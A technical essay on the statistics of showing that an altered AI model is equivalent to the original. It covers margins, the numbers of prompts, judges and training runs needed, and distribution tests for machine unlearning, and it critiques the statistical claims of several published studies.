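A researcher can find almost any two models equivalent by choosing a wide enough margin, so a finding of equivalence means little unless the margin is well justified. The best justification is based on the consequences of a change. For a rise in harmful answers, a developer can estimate how many people would receive them and how much damage they could do. One extra harmful answer per 1,000 conversations means 1,000 more a day on a service with a million conversations a day, and the developer has to decide whether that is tolerable. The answer will differ between rude jokes and instructions for making explosives, so a single margin for "safety" as a whole makes little sense.

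When nobody's safety is at stake, the margin can come from practical use, such as the loss of accuracy at which customers would rather pay for the original model. The experimenter can also set the margin below the benefit that the change might destroy. Medical researchers do this when they test a new drug against an established one, because if the margin were as large as the old drug's advantage over a placebo, a drug no better than a placebo could pass. Manzoni's margin looks generous by this standard. Choosing the most-used experts instead of random ones improved OLMoE's accuracy on GSM8K by 2.5 points, which Manzoni treats as proof that the choice matters, yet a loss of nearly two points would have counted as negligible.

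Choi and colleagues based their ten-point margin on the design of their benchmark. They had adjusted the puzzles until a reference model solved about 75%, 50% or 25% of them, give or take ten points, so a gap smaller than ten points falls within the tolerance they used to set the difficulty levels. This justifies the margin by the precision of the benchmark rather than by how large a change would matter to users. One of the 12 models solved only 14.7% of the English puzzles, so a ten-point drop would have meant losing about two thirds of its correct answers.

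Another common choice is to base the margin on random variation between training runs. Habbati and colleagues chose five points because recovery rates on CIFAR-10 typically vary by three or four points between seeds, and they argue that a smaller difference can't be distinguished from noise. This is partly reasonable, because if a developer would be willing to release whichever model a new seed produced, a change no larger than the usual variation between seeds may not deserve much attention.

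A researcher can still measure an average precisely when single runs are noisy. Habbati and colleagues compared averages over ten classes and three seeds, and on CIFAR-10 those averages varied by less than one point between seeds. They could have used a much narrower margin there and probably still passed. On CIFAR-100, a margin of five points is far too wide for the recovery test. An untrained network scored 22.4% and the three unlearned versions scored between 25.5% and 27.4%, so an unlearned network could pass as equivalent to an untrained one.

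A margin based on noise also undoes the main advantage of equivalence testing, which is that poor measurement makes a claim of sameness harder to support. Suppose two developers each fine-tune a model, and in both cases this lowers the true accuracy by three points. The standard deviation between training runs is one point for the first developer and four for the second, and both set the margin at 1.5 standard deviations. The first developer's margin is 1.5 points, so the model should fail the test. The second developer's margin is six points, so with enough runs that developer can show that a three-point loss is "equivalent" to no loss. Noise is a good reason to do more runs, but not to tolerate a larger loss.

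Small changes to the margin can also decide the result. Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026), in *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts*, trained small language models with five different ways of routing text to experts and tested all ten pairs for equivalence. Their measure was *loss*, which is lower when a model predicts the next word better:

| Margin (loss) | Equivalent pairs |
|---|---|
| 0.02 | 5 of 10 |
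| 0.03 | 10 of 10 |
| 0.05 | 10 of 10 |

They adopted a margin of 0.03 and reported that all five designs were equivalent, although six of the ten pairs also differed significantly. For the pair that differed most, the 90% interval ran from −0.030 to −0.017, and they counted this as a pass even though it touched the edge of the margin. To justify 0.03, they compared it with the variation between seeds, which was 0.013 for one design, and with the 0.033 advantage of a sixth design that they considered clearly better. Both numbers come from the same study. A reader who considers a difference of 0.033 important may reasonably doubt that 0.029 is negligible.

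Equivalence on one measure also doesn't establish equivalence on another. When Ternovtsii and Bilak tested three of the designs on multiple-choice questions with a margin of two percentage points, only one of nine comparisons showed equivalence. The design with the lowest loss was significantly worse than the other two on two of the three tests. All the models scored close to chance, so these differences may not mean much. Still, a developer who claims that "performance" is unchanged should say which measure showed equivalence.

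Researchers can publish the margin before the experiment to guard against the suspicion that they picked a convenient one. They can also report the 90% interval, as Ternovtsii and Bilak did for their closest case, so that readers can apply a stricter margin.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), a voluntary aid to complying with the AI Act, lets developers do less testing of a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model whose risks they have already assessed and found acceptable. Among other conditions, the new model's scores on relevant benchmarks must all be no higher than the reference model's, within a negligible margin of error. Higher scores mean more dangerous capabilities, so this condition has the one-sided form of a non-inferiority test.

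The code gives no number for "negligible" and doesn't name a statistical test. "Margin of error" normally means the uncertainty of a measurement, not an equivalence margin. A developer who confused the two could run a short benchmark, find an increase in score that isn't statistically significant, and call the models similar. Under a stricter reading, the uncertainty has to be negligible, so the developer needs a benchmark long enough to rule out any increase that would matter.

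## How many prompts, runs and judges are needed

An equivalence test passes only if the 90% interval for the difference fits inside the margin, so a developer needs enough data to make that interval narrow. The kind of data depends on the claim. Testing a claim about one fine-tuned model's accuracy requires enough questions, and testing a claim about what people notice requires enough judges. Testing a claim about a training procedure requires enough training runs, and adding questions can't make up for having too few runs.

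### Asking both models the same questions

Suppose both models answer the same *n* questions. Score a question +1 if only the altered model gets it right, −1 if only the original does, and 0 if they are both right or both wrong. The average score is the difference in accuracy, Δ. The average of the squared scores is the discordance rate, *D*, because squaring turns +1 and −1 into 1. A variance is the average square minus the squared average, so

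variance of the accuracy difference = (*D* − Δ²) / *n*

If the models are equally accurate, Δ is zero and the variance is *D*/*n*. If they answered separate sets of questions, it would be 2*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*, where *p* is their accuracy. With 1,000 questions, 50% accuracy and 12% discordance (the median in Singh's collection of compressed models), the standard error is 1.1 points for shared questions and 2.2 for separate ones. Separate sets would need to be about four times as large for the same precision, because one model might get the easier set by chance.

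In *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) pair the original and compressed models' answers to each question to detect small losses from compression. They use a one-sided McNemar's test, which considers only the questions that exactly one of the two models answers correctly. The p-value is the probability of at least the observed number of changes from right to wrong if each of those questions were equally likely to change in either direction.

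The smallest accuracy loss that Kübler and colleagues highlight is 0.29 percentage points on 20,282 questions, in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model whose working memory of the conversation they stored at lower precision. The published rates imply that about 453 answers went from right to wrong and 395 from wrong to right. If each of these 848 changes had been equally likely to go either way, at least 453 would have gone from right to wrong only 2.5% of the time. The researchers write that drops of 0.3% "can be confidently attributed to actual degradations".

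"Confidently" is too strong for this case. They calculated three p-values, each combining the benchmarks in a different way, and got 0.025, 0.046 and 0.076. They flag a model if any of the three is below 0.05, and acknowledge that this rule could raise false alarms up to 15% of the time. They also checked a dozen other compressed models, which made at least one false alarm more likely. The loss is still probably real, because the same change lowered a smaller Llama model's score by 0.79 points, with a p-value of about 0.00002.

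But this test only checks whether there is a difference, not whether the difference matters to a developer. The 90% interval for the larger model's loss runs from about 0.05 to 0.5 points, so a developer with a margin of one point could use the same data to show that the compressed model is equivalent to the original. Another compressed version of that model lost nearly the same amount, 0.20 points, but was not flagged because its lowest p-value was 0.061.

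Kübler and colleagues also measured how many results change when nobody alters the model. When they ran the smaller Llama model twice with the same command and no random sampling, 1.3% of its results changed between right and wrong. With different hardware or software, up to 2.8% changed. Computers round numbers differently depending on how they divide up the work, and a tiny rounding difference can change a word and then everything after it. A discordance rate of 2% could therefore occur without any fine-tuning.

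To save computing, they suggest removing questions whose results are unlikely to change. They ran one model ten times, with some randomness, on a benchmark of 12,032 questions, and the result never changed on 5,604 of them. Dropping those questions nearly halved the test but kept 86–89% of the questions on which two compressed models later differed from the original. This would be risky for a safety test, because it would remove any request the original model refused all ten times, and developers most need to know if a fine-tuned model starts answering those requests.

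### A formula that comes up 28% short

Singh gives a formula for the number of questions that an equivalence test needs:

*n* = ((*z*<sub>α</sub> + *z*<sub>β</sub>) × √*D* / *m*)²

Here *m* is the margin, and the two *z* values are numbers of standard errors. For a 5% error rate, *z*<sub>α</sub> is 1.645, because the estimate must be at least that many standard errors inside the margin to pass. For 80% power, *z*<sub>β</sub> is 0.842, which leaves some room for the estimate to miss the true value. The median discordance rate on MMLU in Singh's collection is 14.0%. At that rate, the formula gives 2,164 questions for a margin of two points and, because halving the margin always quadruples the number, 8,656 for one point.

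However, these numbers give only 60% power, because both one-sided tests must pass. If the models are equally accurate, the estimate can fail by being too high or too low, and Singh's formula gives each a 20% chance. Both can't happen at once, so the total chance of failing is 40%. To keep the total at 20%, each test may fail only 10% of the time, so the formula needs 1.282 in place of 0.842.

Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, derive a formula with this correction. Singh's appendix explains why the error term is one-sided but gives no reason for using 0.842 in the power term, and the paper explicitly assumes a true difference of zero. The corrected numbers are 39% higher:

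| Benchmark (two-point margin) | Median discordance | Singh's number | Needed for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 4.8% | 749 | 1,038 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 7.7% | 1,184 | 1,640 |
| MMLU | 14.0% | 2,164 | 2,998 |
| All benchmarks pooled | 12.0% | 1,855 | 2,570 |

GPQA needs the fewest questions although it is harder than MMLU for these models, because compression changed fewer of its results.

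The correction matters most when a benchmark is close to the required size. GSM8K's test set has 1,319 questions, which is enough under Singh's formula but gives only 67% power with typical discordance. In Singh's audit of published claims, one paper used 1,838 questions when the formula required 2,010. The corrected requirement is about 2,780, so that test had only a 54% chance of showing equivalence even if compression did no harm. The other ten evaluations that Singh could assess were large enough under both requirements.

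After the correction, showing equivalence within the margin takes more questions than detecting a difference as large as the margin, the opposite of what Singh writes. On MMLU, the equivalence test needs about 3,000 questions, and an ordinary two-sided test needs about 2,750 to detect a two-point difference with 80% power.

Singh's formula is right for a non-inferiority test, which has to rule out a difference in only one direction. A developer who wants to rule out a two-point loss on MMLU gets 80% power from 2,164 questions if the fine-tuned model is exactly as accurate as the original.

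Equivalence is much harder to show if fine-tuning causes even a small true loss. If it lowers the true MMLU score by half a point, the developer needs about 3,900 questions to show equivalence within two points. A one-point loss requires about 8,700 questions, and a loss of 1.5 points requires about 35,000, more than twice as many as MMLU contains. The discordance rate is also a guess until someone measures it. If it is 25.9%, the upper quartile of Singh's MMLU results, the developer needs about 5,500 questions even with no true loss. A developer should therefore measure discordance in a small pilot before choosing *n*.

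### How large a panel has to be

In a triangle test for similarity, the size of the panel likewise depends on how small a difference the experimenter wants to rule out. To rule out with 80% power that 20% of people can tell two models' outputs apart, the experimenter needs at least 86 assessors, and declares similarity if 32 or fewer of the 86 pick the odd answer out. The experimenter would then declare similarity 4.9% of the time if 20% of people can tell the outputs apart, and 81% of the time if nobody can.

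| Share to rule out | Judgements needed if nobody can tell | Judgements needed if half that share can tell |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 39 | about 150 |
| 20% | 86 | about 340 |
| 10% | 325 | about 1,320 |
| 5% | about 1,270 | about 5,130 |

The last column is the more realistic one for fine-tuning, which usually changes something that a few people can see.

Using more skilled assessors can reduce these numbers. Suppose trained assessors are twice as likely as ordinary users to notice a change. Then a developer who wants to rule out that 10% of users would notice only has to rule out that 20% of trained assessors would, which takes 86 judgements instead of 325. But the developer has to show that the assessors are twice as sensitive, for example by testing both groups on a pair of models with a known small difference.

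The table's figures are for independent judgements, and repeated judgements by one person aren't independent. Suppose a fifth of people always spot the difference and the rest can only guess. An experimenter has ten people judge nine triangles each, and declares similarity if 33 or fewer of the 90 answers are correct. There is an 11% chance that none of the ten can see the difference, in which case the experimenter will probably declare similarity, and a 27% chance that only one can. Overall, the experimenter would wrongly declare similarity about 16% of the time. With 90 different people judging one triangle each, that would happen less than 4% of the time.

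An ordinary test for differences doesn't have this problem with false alarms. If nobody can tell the outputs apart, every answer is a guess, and nine guesses by one person are as independent as nine guesses by nine people. A similarity test starts from the assumption that some people can tell, so the result depends on who is on the panel. A developer therefore can't simply reuse a procedure that allows repeated judgements in a difference test to show similarity.

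Language models make it more tempting to rely on many judgments from one judge, because it is easy to ask the same model 10,000 times. If the prompts are all different, this measures precisely how often that model detects a difference on prompts of that kind, but not how often other judges would. If the model can't tell a subtly wrong drug dose from a correct one, it will miss that change every time, and more calls will only narrow the confidence interval around a wrong estimate. Judges from several companies help if they have different weaknesses, but models trained on similar text may share some. The developer also needs evidence that the judges detect the differences people notice.

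### Do judges and prompts all see the same difference?

Stylianou, Martinez Nuevo and colleagues (2026) ran one of the more careful human comparisons in *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization*. They trained a small language model to adjust a loudspeaker in response to requests such as one for a warmer sound. Eleven listeners rated its results and GPT-4o mini's from 1 to 5 on each of 30 requests, which gave 660 ratings. The small model scored 0.115 points higher on average, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.095). The researchers then tested whether the two models' average ratings were equivalent to within 0.25 points. The 90% interval for the difference, from 0.002 to 0.229, lay within that margin.

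The analysis adjusted for how strict each listener was and how difficult each request was. These adjustments remove only differences that affect both models equally. They don't account for some listeners preferring one model while others prefer the other, or for one model being better at "warmer" requests and the other at "clearer" ones. The published standard error, 0.069, matches what the remaining variation would give if all 330 comparisons were independent.

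If preferences between the models vary from listener to listener, having only eleven listeners limits the precision, however many requests they rate. A standard deviation of just 0.15 points between listeners, or about 0.25 points between requests, would widen the interval enough for the test to fail. Variation of that size seems quite plausible for a matter of taste. The ratings are decent evidence that these eleven people found the models similar on these 30 requests, but weaker evidence about other listeners and requests.

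### Training runs

The same problem arises with training, because a claim about a fine-tuning procedure has to cover the variation between random seeds that Fraser and colleagues found. If the developer trains *r* models with each of two methods, Knopov and Shvai's formula is

*r* = 2 × σ² × (*z*<sub>α</sub> + *z*<sub>β/2</sub>)² / *m*²

where σ is the standard deviation of the score between runs and *z*<sub>β/2</sub> is 1.282 for 80% power. More test questions reduce the part of σ that comes from having a limited test, but not the part that comes from training.

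Knopov and Shvai came to the formula after one of their own tests failed. Knopov had compared two ways of training an image model, with two runs each, on how well the model distinguished familiar kinds of pictures from unfamiliar ones. The average scores were within 0.006 of each other on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, but the test for equivalence within 0.01 still failed, with a p-value of 0.33. Knopov and Shvai later calculated that two runs per method had about a 3% chance of passing, and that an 80% chance would have required 12 runs each, even if the methods were exactly equal.

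Even the 12 is very uncertain, because they had to estimate σ from the same four runs. The approximate 95% interval for the number of runs is 4 to 3,542. They therefore recommend running a pilot, then planning the main experiment with a cautious, high estimate of σ rather than the pilot's best estimate. They don't trust the formula for fewer than five runs per method.

The formula also explains why Manzoni's result on database queries was inconclusive. For paired runs, the formula has no factor of 2, and σ is the standard deviation of the differences between paired runs. In Manzoni's eight pairs, σ was about 2.8 points, larger than the two-point margin. After an adjustment for the small number of runs, Manzoni would have needed about 19 pairs.

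### When 600 results are fewer than they look

Researchers often get large numbers by repeating a smaller set of tasks. If each task contributes *k* results, and results from the same task have a correlation of ρ, then *n* results carry about as much information as

*n* / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Agents are where this matters most, because each run is expensive and good tasks are hard to write. Shihab, Swaqeeb and Al Ahsan (2026), in *Stateful CARS*, studied a method for making agents obey rules that depend on earlier steps, such as allowing a refund only after the customer has logged in. They describe the evidence on whether their agent is more useful as "a null at pilot scale", which is an appropriately modest description.

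Suppose a pilot of this kind compares two agents on 90 pairs of runs, six for each of 15 tasks, with a generous margin of ten points. If 20% of the pairs are discordant and all 90 are independent, the chance of showing equivalence is at best 37%. If the correlation within tasks is 0.5, the 90 pairs provide only as much information as about 26 independent pairs. The 90% interval then extends 14.5 points either side of the estimate, so the test can't show equivalence even if the agents have identical scores. More runs of the same tasks won't help much, because with this correlation 15 tasks can't provide more information than 30 independent pairs.

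*DreamBench-SWE* (2026), a benchmark for software agents, treats each task as one unit in its main analysis. Its appendix explains that if three seeds are pooled in McNemar's test, an agent that beats another on the same task all three times is credited with three separate pieces of evidence, even though the runs share the same hidden difficulty.

*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) shows how repeated runs can make a result look too precise. It tests for equivalence within five points using the average scores from three runs. The runs differed only because the server's output wasn't perfectly repeatable, so their scores varied very little. That variation shows how much the score changes between repeats of the same test, but not how much it would change with other questions. The paper acknowledges this and says that matching the individual answers to 5,000 questions would be a stronger test.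 That test would have needed no new model calls, but the researchers hadn't linked the answers across conditions.

Ignoring the structure of the data can also make a test too strict. *MisconceptDialogue* (2026) compares ways of running AI mathematics tutors, using 530 dialogues for each (five models in each of 106 scenarios). Its equivalence test treats all the dialogues as independent. Three of the 15 comparisons showed equivalence at a margin of five points, and all 15 did at ten points. The five dialogues from each scenario are probably correlated, which makes the published intervals too narrow. But if all the tutors faced the same scenarios, comparing matched dialogues would narrow the intervals. Readers can't tell which effect is larger without the individual results.

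Conversely, a large set of questions can obscure that the developer tested only one run. *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations* (2026) compared pairs of runs of the same undefended agent, changing only the seed. McNemar's test found a significant difference in 3 of 52 pairs, about as many as a 5% error rate should produce. But in a further simulation with no real effect, comparing one run with another showed an effect 22% of the time for one agent and 17% for another. According to the paper, these two rates don't estimate the test's true false-alarm rate, because every simulation reused the same twelve runs per agent. They do show that chance variation between two runs can look like a real effect, and it could also make two different agents look the same.

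### An unlearning test with a stated power

*K-Bench* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) is one of the few unlearning benchmarks that report the statistical power of their tests. It gives an AI agent private facts about invented people, such as birth dates and addresses, and tests whether unlearning stops the agent from revealing them. A question counts as leaked if the secret appears anywhere in the agent's reasoning, tool use, final answer or later summary.

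The researchers chose their statistical tests before running the experiments. They used McNemar's test to compare leaks with and without unlearning on 600 results, from 200 questions each run with three seeds. They calculated that this gave more than 95% power to detect a 30% relative fall in the leak rate, assuming a correlation of 0.7 between the two sets of results. That figure is about right for most of their experiments, where the original agent leaked on at least 22% of questions. At the lowest leak rate they accepted, 10%, a 30% fall is only three percentage points, and the power is closer to 90%.

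Pooling the seeds is reasonable if each one draws a fresh set of questions. The benchmark has 3,200 usable questions about the people to be forgotten, so three random sets of 200 would barely overlap. If the seeds reuse the same 200 questions, pooling is a serious mistake, because Yu and colleagues switch off random sampling and the agent would mostly repeat its answers. For example, if five questions stop leaking after unlearning and none start, the p-value is 0.06. Counting each of the five three times would lower it to 0.00006 without adding any evidence.

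An unlearning method must also preserve the facts that the agent wasn't supposed to forget, and the stated power doesn't cover this. Yu and colleagues require the leak rate on those facts to change by less than five percentage points, but they apply this limit to the measured change, not to a confidence interval. If 12% of results were discordant, an equivalence test with that margin would have 94% power with 600 independent questions but only 31% with 200. Their survey tested each of 20 published methods on 200 questions. These are enough questions to show that a method failed to stop most leaks, but too few to show reliably that it left other knowledge intact.

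### Ten benchmarks at once

A developer who says that fine-tuning left "performance" unchanged usually means performance on several benchmarks. Suppose there are ten, each with enough questions to give its equivalence test 80% power, and the fine-tuned model truly matches the original on all of them. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten tests show equivalence is 0.8<sup>10</sup>, or about 11%. Shared sources of error, such as one unlucky training run, would raise that chance somewhat because the tests would tend to pass or fail together.

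For an 80% chance of passing all ten tests, each needs about 98% power. With MMLU's discordance rate and a two-point margin, that takes about 5,400 questions per benchmark instead of 3,000. The developer can keep the 5% error rate for each test because the claim is that every benchmark is within its margin. If the claim is false, at least one benchmark has a real loss beyond its margin, and the test on that benchmark has at most a 5% chance of passing.

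If nothing had changed, ten tests for a difference at the 5% level would raise at least one false alarm 40% of the time, so careful researchers often lower the threshold for each test to 0.5%. This correction guards against reporting a difference that isn't there, but it makes a real loss easier to miss. With 2,164 MMLU questions, a test detects a true two-point loss about 70% of the time without the correction and 37% of the time with it. A developer could therefore follow good statistical practice, find no significant difference on any benchmark, and have weaker evidence that the model is unchanged than if the uncorrected tests had found none. K-Bench applies a milder correction to its tests for damage to retained knowledge, which also makes damage harder to detect.

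Some papers report equivalence one measure at a time and are clear about the limits. *Orchestrating LLM Agents for Scientific Research* (2026) compares exam questions written by AI agents with an existing set, on many criteria such as accuracy and clarity. The two sets passed the equivalence test on many individual criteria, but the paper says the results don't support equivalence on all of them. It used a margin of 0.2 standard deviations, partly because 0.1 would have required an impractically large sample. That is a fair reason for not testing a stricter margin, but it doesn't show that a difference of 0.2 is harmless.

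Testing the average of all ten benchmarks takes far fewer questions than testing each one, but a model that had lost five points on a single benchmark would probably pass.

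## Which model to compare with, and by what distance

A developer who has enough prompts, runs and judges still has to choose a reference model and a way to measure the altered model's distance from it. A formal definition of unlearning seems to settle both choices. It compares the unlearned model with one retrained without the forget set, based on everything the two models might do rather than an average score.

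### The formal standard for unlearning

Training involves chance, so one procedure can produce many different models. The definition therefore compares two procedures. One trains a model on all the data and then unlearns the forget set, while the other trains a model on the retain set alone. Write *U* for a model from the first procedure and *R* for a model from the second. *Attribute-to-Delete* (2024) gives the standard as a pair of inequalities, which must hold for every set *S* of possible models:

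Pr(*U* in *S*) ≤ e<sup>ε</sup> × Pr(*R* in *S*) + δ

Pr(*R* in *S*) ≤ e<sup>ε</sup> × Pr(*U* in *S*) + δ

The tolerance ε limits how much likelier any result can be under one procedure than under the other, and δ is a small allowance for exceptions. If both are zero, the procedures produce the same distribution of models, which researchers call exact unlearning. If ε is 0.1 and δ is zero, no result can be more than 10.5% likelier under either procedure than under the other. If somebody receives a model from one of the two procedures, chosen by a coin toss, no amount of testing can justify more than 52.5% confidence about which procedure produced it. That limit rises to 73% at ε = 1 and to 99.3% at ε = 5.

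So ε works as an equivalence margin. Researchers adapted the idea from differential privacy, which limits what a published result can reveal about any one person's data. It is hard to prove that an unlearning method for neural networks meets the standard, and according to *Attribute-to-Delete*, most research only checks this by experiment. *Are we making progress in unlearning?* (2024), which reports on a public competition, compares methods by fixing δ at a small value and estimating each method's ε.

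Versions of the definition differ on which model is the reference. The inequalities above compare the unlearned model with one retrained with the original training algorithm. *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* (2025) only requires that the unlearned model be nearly indistinguishable from the output of *some* algorithm that has no access to the forget set. This looser version doesn't penalise a developer for harmless changes in training settings. But a procedure that replaced the model with random weights would satisfy it perfectly, so the developer also has to show that the model is still useful.

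Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026), in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, turn the looser definition into a guessing game. The auditor divides some of the data into batches, picks half of them at random, trains a model on those batches and the retain set, and then unlearns those batches. The auditor must then guess from the unlearned model which batches the model was trained on. If the auditor does much better than chance, ε must be large, and the auditor's score gives a lower bound on it.

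Common methods such as gradient ascent often had lower bounds above 50, which means some result could be more than 10<sup>21</sup> times more likely under one procedure than the other. This is strong evidence that they don't meet any useful version of the standard. Methods with a mathematical guarantee had very small lower bounds, but a small lower bound doesn't show that ε is small, because the auditor may have guessed badly. The support for those methods comes from their proofs, and the audit adds only that it found no violation of their guarantees.

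### Two distances between distributions

A *two-sample test* takes a sample from each of two distributions and asks whether they differ. It needs a measure of distance, and a popular choice is the *maximum mean discrepancy*, or MMD. The experimenter chooses a function *k* that scores how similar two items are, then calculates

MMD² = average *k*(*x*, *x*′) + average *k*(*y*, *y*′) − 2 × average *k*(*x*, *y*)

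where *x* and *x*′ come from the first sample and *y* and *y*′ from the second. If the distributions are the same, a mixed pair is on average as similar as a pair from one source, and the distance is about zero. This is close to the same-or-different taste test that Lawless describes, with a formula in place of the panel.

The *hockey-stick divergence* corresponds directly to the formal standard. For distributions *P* and *Q* it is

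HS = the largest value of *P*(*S*) − e<sup>ε</sup> × *Q*(*S*) over all sets *S*

The divergence is zero in both directions exactly when the two inequalities hold with δ = 0. Suppose ε is 0.1 and 10% of retrained models show some behaviour. If 11% of unlearned models show it, the difference is within the tolerance, but if 12% do, the divergence is at least 0.12 − e^0.1 × 0.10, or about 0.01, and the method fails the standard.

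To decide whether a measured distance could be due to chance, the experimenter can pool the two samples, split them at random into two groups and measure the distance again. After many such splits, the original distance counts as significant if it is larger than 95% of the distances between random groups.

### Ten forgotten images

Ribero, Schrab and Gretton (2026), in *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests*, applied several such tests to the same unlearned models and got opposite results. They trained a small image classifier on CIFAR-10 and used simplified versions of four unlearning methods to make it forget ten randomly chosen images. The formal standard is about distributions of models, so each item in their samples was a whole trained model. They produced 5,000 models with each procedure and split them into ten groups of 500, so they could run every test ten times. Training 500 copies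 is feasible for a tiny network but impractical for a large language model.

They also retrained two controls from scratch without the ten images, so neither had anything to unlearn. One control trained for half as long as the reference models, and the other used batches twice as large. The table gives the share of the ten repetitions in which each test found a difference from the reference models.

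| Procedure | MMD, DrMMD and hockey-stick, ε = 0 | KALE, ε = 0 | Hockey-stick, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the retain set | 100% | 20% | 100% |
| Pruning influential neurons | 100% | 0% | 10% |
| Selective synaptic dampening | 100% | 0% | 10% |
| Training on random labels | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Control: retrained for half as long | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| Control: retrained with larger batches | 100% | 0% | 40% |

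At ε = 0, three tests detected a difference from retraining for every unlearning method every time. With the same models and sample sizes, KALE, which estimates the average logarithm of the ratio between two distributions, missed the difference for three of the four methods in all ten attempts. A researcher who used only KALE could have reported "no significant difference from retraining" for those three methods. The other tests show that there was a difference, so KALE's result reflects its low power to detect this kind of difference.

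KALE does better than MMD on some data. When Ribero and colleagues looked for small bumps in simulated particle-physics data, KALE found the bump in 54% of trials in one setting, and MMD in only 4%. With a much larger bump at a lower energy, MMD found it in 62% of trials and KALE in 32%. They suggest that KALE did badly on unlearning because the data had ten dimensions or because the ratio was hard to estimate. They also built a test that combines several distances, so that researchers don't have to guess beforehand which will work.

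The choice of distance matters for language models too. *New framework for auditing machine unlearning* (Ribero, 2026), an article for a general audience, gives the example of a model that produces something unusual about one person only when a user prompts it in a very exact way and otherwise behaves normally. MMD detects broad shifts well but could miss this behavior.

The results for the two controls show a problem with the reference. Three tests rejected both controls every time at ε = 0. Even with a tolerance of 0.1, the hockey-stick test rejected the large-batch control, which was never trained on the images, more often than the pruned model, which was trained on them and then had some neurons removed. Ribero and colleagues say that the tests are working correctly, because training settings do change the distribution of models. They reject the assumption that any difference from one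 particular kind of retrained model means that unlearning failed.

Shuffling may have made the last column too strict. Shuffled groups show how large the distance gets by chance when two distributions are identical, not when they differ by the tolerated amount, so a procedure just inside the tolerance could fail more than 5% of the time.

### Closer to which model?

Ribero and colleagues propose a *three-sample test*, which asks whether the unlearned model is closer to the retrained model or to the original. They use MMD as the distance and calculate

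*z* = (squared distance to retrained − squared distance to original) / standard error

Ribero and colleagues reject an unlearning method if *z* is above 1.645, which means its models are significantly closer to the original. The test rejected fine-tuning, pruning and synaptic dampening in every repetition. It never rejected training on random labels or either of the controls. They caution that their versions of the unlearning methods were too simple to rank the methods.

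The three-sample test fixes the false alarms about honest retraining, but its null hypothesis is that unlearning was effective. An unlearning method therefore passes by default, and a small sample makes passing easier. If the models trained on random labels were exactly as far from the original as from the retrained reference, the test would reject about 5% of the time, and ten passes in a row would happen about 60% of the time. The published result therefore can't distinguish a method that worked from one that got only halfway.

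The experimenter can swap the hypotheses by starting from the assumption that the unlearned model is at least as close to the original as to the retrained model. The calculation stays the same, but the method now passes only if *z* is below −1.645. Ribero and colleagues could run this version on their existing data, though the controls might not pass. Ten images probably affect a model much less than half its training time does, so a model that trained for half as long may be almost equally far from both references. An inconclusive result would be reasonable in that case.

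Even a pass in the swapped test would show only which reference is closer. An unlearned model could be far from both, for example because the unlearning had wrecked it, and still be slightly closer to the retrained one. To rule this out, the experimenter needs a limit on the distance to the retrained model. Liu and Gandy (2026), in *Kernel Tests of Equivalence*, provide a test for this. Its null hypothesis is that the MMD is at least a margin θ, and in one version the experimenter declares equivalence only if

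estimated MMD + allowance for sampling error < θ

They get the allowance by repeatedly resampling the data. Another version uses a normal approximation and has more power, but they find that with a small margin it can lead to false findings of equivalence more often than it should. They also show how to calculate θ from the desired power. This is convenient, but it bases the margin on what the test can show rather than on how large a difference matters.

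No margin will work if removing the forget set changes the models less than an ordinary change of settings does. A margin wide enough to accept models actually retrained without the forget set would then also accept the original model, which has unlearned nothing. Such a small effect seems quite possible when the forget set is ten images out of tens of thousands. In that case, the experimenter needs a distance measured mainly on the forgotten examples.

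### Training order and the missing target

Researchers disagree about the retrained model's settings, and many standard unlearning methods can't reliably match that model. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (Yu, He and colleagues, 2025) shows this for *local* methods, which adjust the model using only the forget set. Gradient ascent is the simplest of them.

Developers usually train a language model in stages, for example first to follow instructions, then to refuse harmful requests and then to do mathematics. Two models that go through the same stages in a different order end up with different weights. Yu and colleagues analyse what happens when both then unlearn the same data. For linear regression, they prove that after *t* steps of gradient ascent the difference between the two sets of weights is

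difference after *t* steps = (I + *M*)<sup>*t*</sup> × initial difference

where I is the identity matrix and *M* depends on the forget set and the step size. Each step multiplies the part of the difference that involves the forget set by more than one. If the factor is 1.05, that part grows about 130-fold in 100 steps. The models' predictions also move apart, so they can't both stay close to the same retrained model.

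Giving each training order its own retrained reference doesn't fix the method. The two references stay a fixed distance apart while the unlearned models keep separating, so eventually at least one model must fail to match its reference. But developers stop unlearning after relatively few steps to avoid ruining the model, and the proof doesn't establish how large the gap is by then.

Yu and colleagues therefore ran experiments on Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 14 billion weights. They fine-tuned each model on the same four datasets in four different orders, then made it unlearn one dataset, a set of refusals to unsafe requests. After one pass of gradient ascent, the average log-probability of a refusal in the smallest Llama model fell by 7.9 when the refusals came first in training, but by only 0.2 when they came last. The effect of unlearning on mathematics scores varied by more than 20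 percentage points between training orders. These experiments show that the outcome depends on a model's history, though they don't measure how far each model was from a retrained one.

This result means that a developer who doesn't know a model's training history can't assume that a local unlearning recipe that worked on one model will work on another, even if both learned from exactly the same data. It doesn't cover methods that also use the retain set, prepare for unlearning during training or come with a certified guarantee. Ribero's claim that the work shows a model "can never perfectly “forget” data just by tweaking its current settings" is therefore too broad.

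### Calibrating on a family of retrained models

If honest retraining can produce many different models, a developer can train several and see how much they vary. *Forget the Data, Keep the Capability* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) does this for models that match pictures of the same person or vehicle across different cameras. Its method, MoME, takes what the model learns from data that may later have to be deleted and stores it from the start in a separate part that the owner can switch off, instead of in the core weights. The owner therefore has to know before training whose data might need deleting.

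Their results show why the reference can't be a model that fails on the deleted people. A model retrained without those people still ranked another picture of the same person first in 90.3% of searches on one benchmark, because it had learned to match pictures of people in general. A test that required failure on the deleted people would therefore reject a model that was never trained on them.

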